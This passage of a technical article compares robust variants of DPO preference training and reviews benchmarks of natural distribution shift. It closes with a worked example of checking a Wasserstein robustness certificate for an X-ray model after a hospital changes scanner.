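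The substitution has two limitations. First, the theory behind the penalty assumes a radius that shrinks like 1/√n, which suits sampling error, but a difference between two groups of users does not shrink as the dataset grows. Second, if new users prefer the other answer to the same prompt, the label flips while the text stays the same, and the loss rises by exactly m. This is the most direct form of a change in preferences, but a gradient taken only in the prompt and the answers does not measure it.

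In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model, on preferences from an automatic scorer that rewarded mostly fear and a little anger in the text. They then evaluated it with more weight on anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the weights changed, while the Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler versions stayed steady and overtook it. In a second experiment, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, both robust versions beat ordinary DPO on all five scoring criteria, three of which were not used in training.

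A third experiment used six standard tests of ability. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for following instructions (IFEval) and competition mathematics (MATH), and the average over all six tests. For the smaller model, it shows the better of the two settings reported for each robust method.

| Model and training | IFEval | MATH | Mean of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, ordinary DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.283 |
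| 1 billion, Wasserstein | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.292 |
| 1 billion, Kullback–Leibler | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.293 |
| 3 billion, ordinary DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.330 |
| 3 billion, Wasserstein | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.340 |
| 3 billion, Kullback–Leibler | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.387 |

The Wasserstein version improves instruction-following scores by 0.04 and 0.07 and barely improves other scores. The Kullback–Leibler version, which only reweights the existing examples, does at least as well on average and much better on the larger model. It was the only version that Xu and colleagues had the resources to run on a model with eight billion parameters, where it raised the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 0.62 to 0.75 but lowered the score on a test of multistep reasoning from 0.44 to 0.36.

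The Wasserstein version would probably have the advantage if distances between texts captured what matters to users. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, warns that the transport cost may not reflect similarity as people see it, and that caution can make a model less useful on average. These experiments also used an automatic scorer instead of human users to supply the preferences, and testing on mathematics changes the task more than the preferences.

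### Shifts that nobody designed

Broader benchmarks of natural shifts are less encouraging. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) tests whether image classifiers do better on new photographs and video frames than their accuracy on the original test set would predict. Among the more accurate models, those that did were mainly ones trained on far more data, and even extra data did not always help. Most methods designed for robustness gave no protection against the small changes between neighbouring video frames, but on one of the two video datasets, some networks trained against small pixel perturbations did better than predicted.

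Three years later, the evidence was much the same. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports that many robust training methods did no better than ordinary training in several large benchmarks, and that accuracy before a shift strongly predicts accuracy after it for image classification, language modelling and question answering. It was not yet known whether this also holds for tabular data, such as patient records. These benchmarks cover many methods besides Wasserstein training, so they do not settle its value, but they are a reason to require evidence before expecting it to help.

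They also bear on how to choose between models. At a budget of 0.2, the worst-case risk is lower for the hospital's alternative model, although its mean loss before the shift is higher. If performance before the shift is the better guide, the present model should have the lower loss on most natural shifts. These two rankings can both be correct, because natural shifts need not follow the gradient, and G matters less the further a shift is from that direction.

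Distance-based bounds can also be poor predictors. A well-known bound in domain adaptation, the study of moving a model from one setting to another, adds a measure of divergence between the old and new inputs to the original error. *Generalizing to any diverse distribution* (Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues, 2024) quotes an empirical study that found this theory of little use for predicting how well models generalise in practice. That bound does not use the Wasserstein distance, but Wasserstein bounds face a similar difficulty because two shifts of the same size can have very different effects.

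Loukas and colleagues respond by dropping the requirement that the new distribution be close to the old one. They take the worst case over all distributions that spread widely enough over a known domain, which excludes distributions concentrated on a few bad inputs. These distributions form a Kullback–Leibler ball centred on the uniform distribution over the domain instead of on the data distribution. If a model is wrong on 5% of the domain and the divergence from uniform is at most 0.1, its worst-case error rate is about 17%. The hard part is defining the domain and measuring the error rate evenly across it. For X-rays, defining the domain means describing every image a scanner could realistically produce.

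### Testing a certificate on a new scanner

A hospital that has images of the same patients from both scanners can run a stricter test than any of these. It computes the certificate from the old images and the paired distance, then scores the model on the new images. With a distance of 0.08, the bound for its present model is 0.241. If the average loss on the new images is 0.21, the certificate has held, and the shift has caused a quarter of the rise that the bound allowed. An average of 0.28 would point to a mistake in the calculation, such as a β that is too small or gradients in the wrong units, because the pairing fixes both the labels and the distance.

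The pairs also show how closely the real shift resembles the adversary's. For each patient, let Z be the difference between the new image and the old one, and let ε be the root-mean-square length of these differences. The ratio

E[∇f(X)·Z]/(εG)

is 1 for the uphill displacement and close to zero for a shift unrelated to the gradient. At 0.1, the first-order rise is 0.004, compared with 0.04 in the worst case. A ratio that stays low over several scanner changes would be evidence that the ball is too cautious for this kind of shift, though the next scanner could still be different.

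The second stage is to score the model on new patients a year later, with new labels from experts. By then the mix of patients, the reading standard and the scanner may all have changed. If the model passed the paired test but its loss now exceeds the bound, the hospital can have experts reread some of the old images. Different answers would mean that the reading standard has changed, while the same answers would point to the patients or the scanner.
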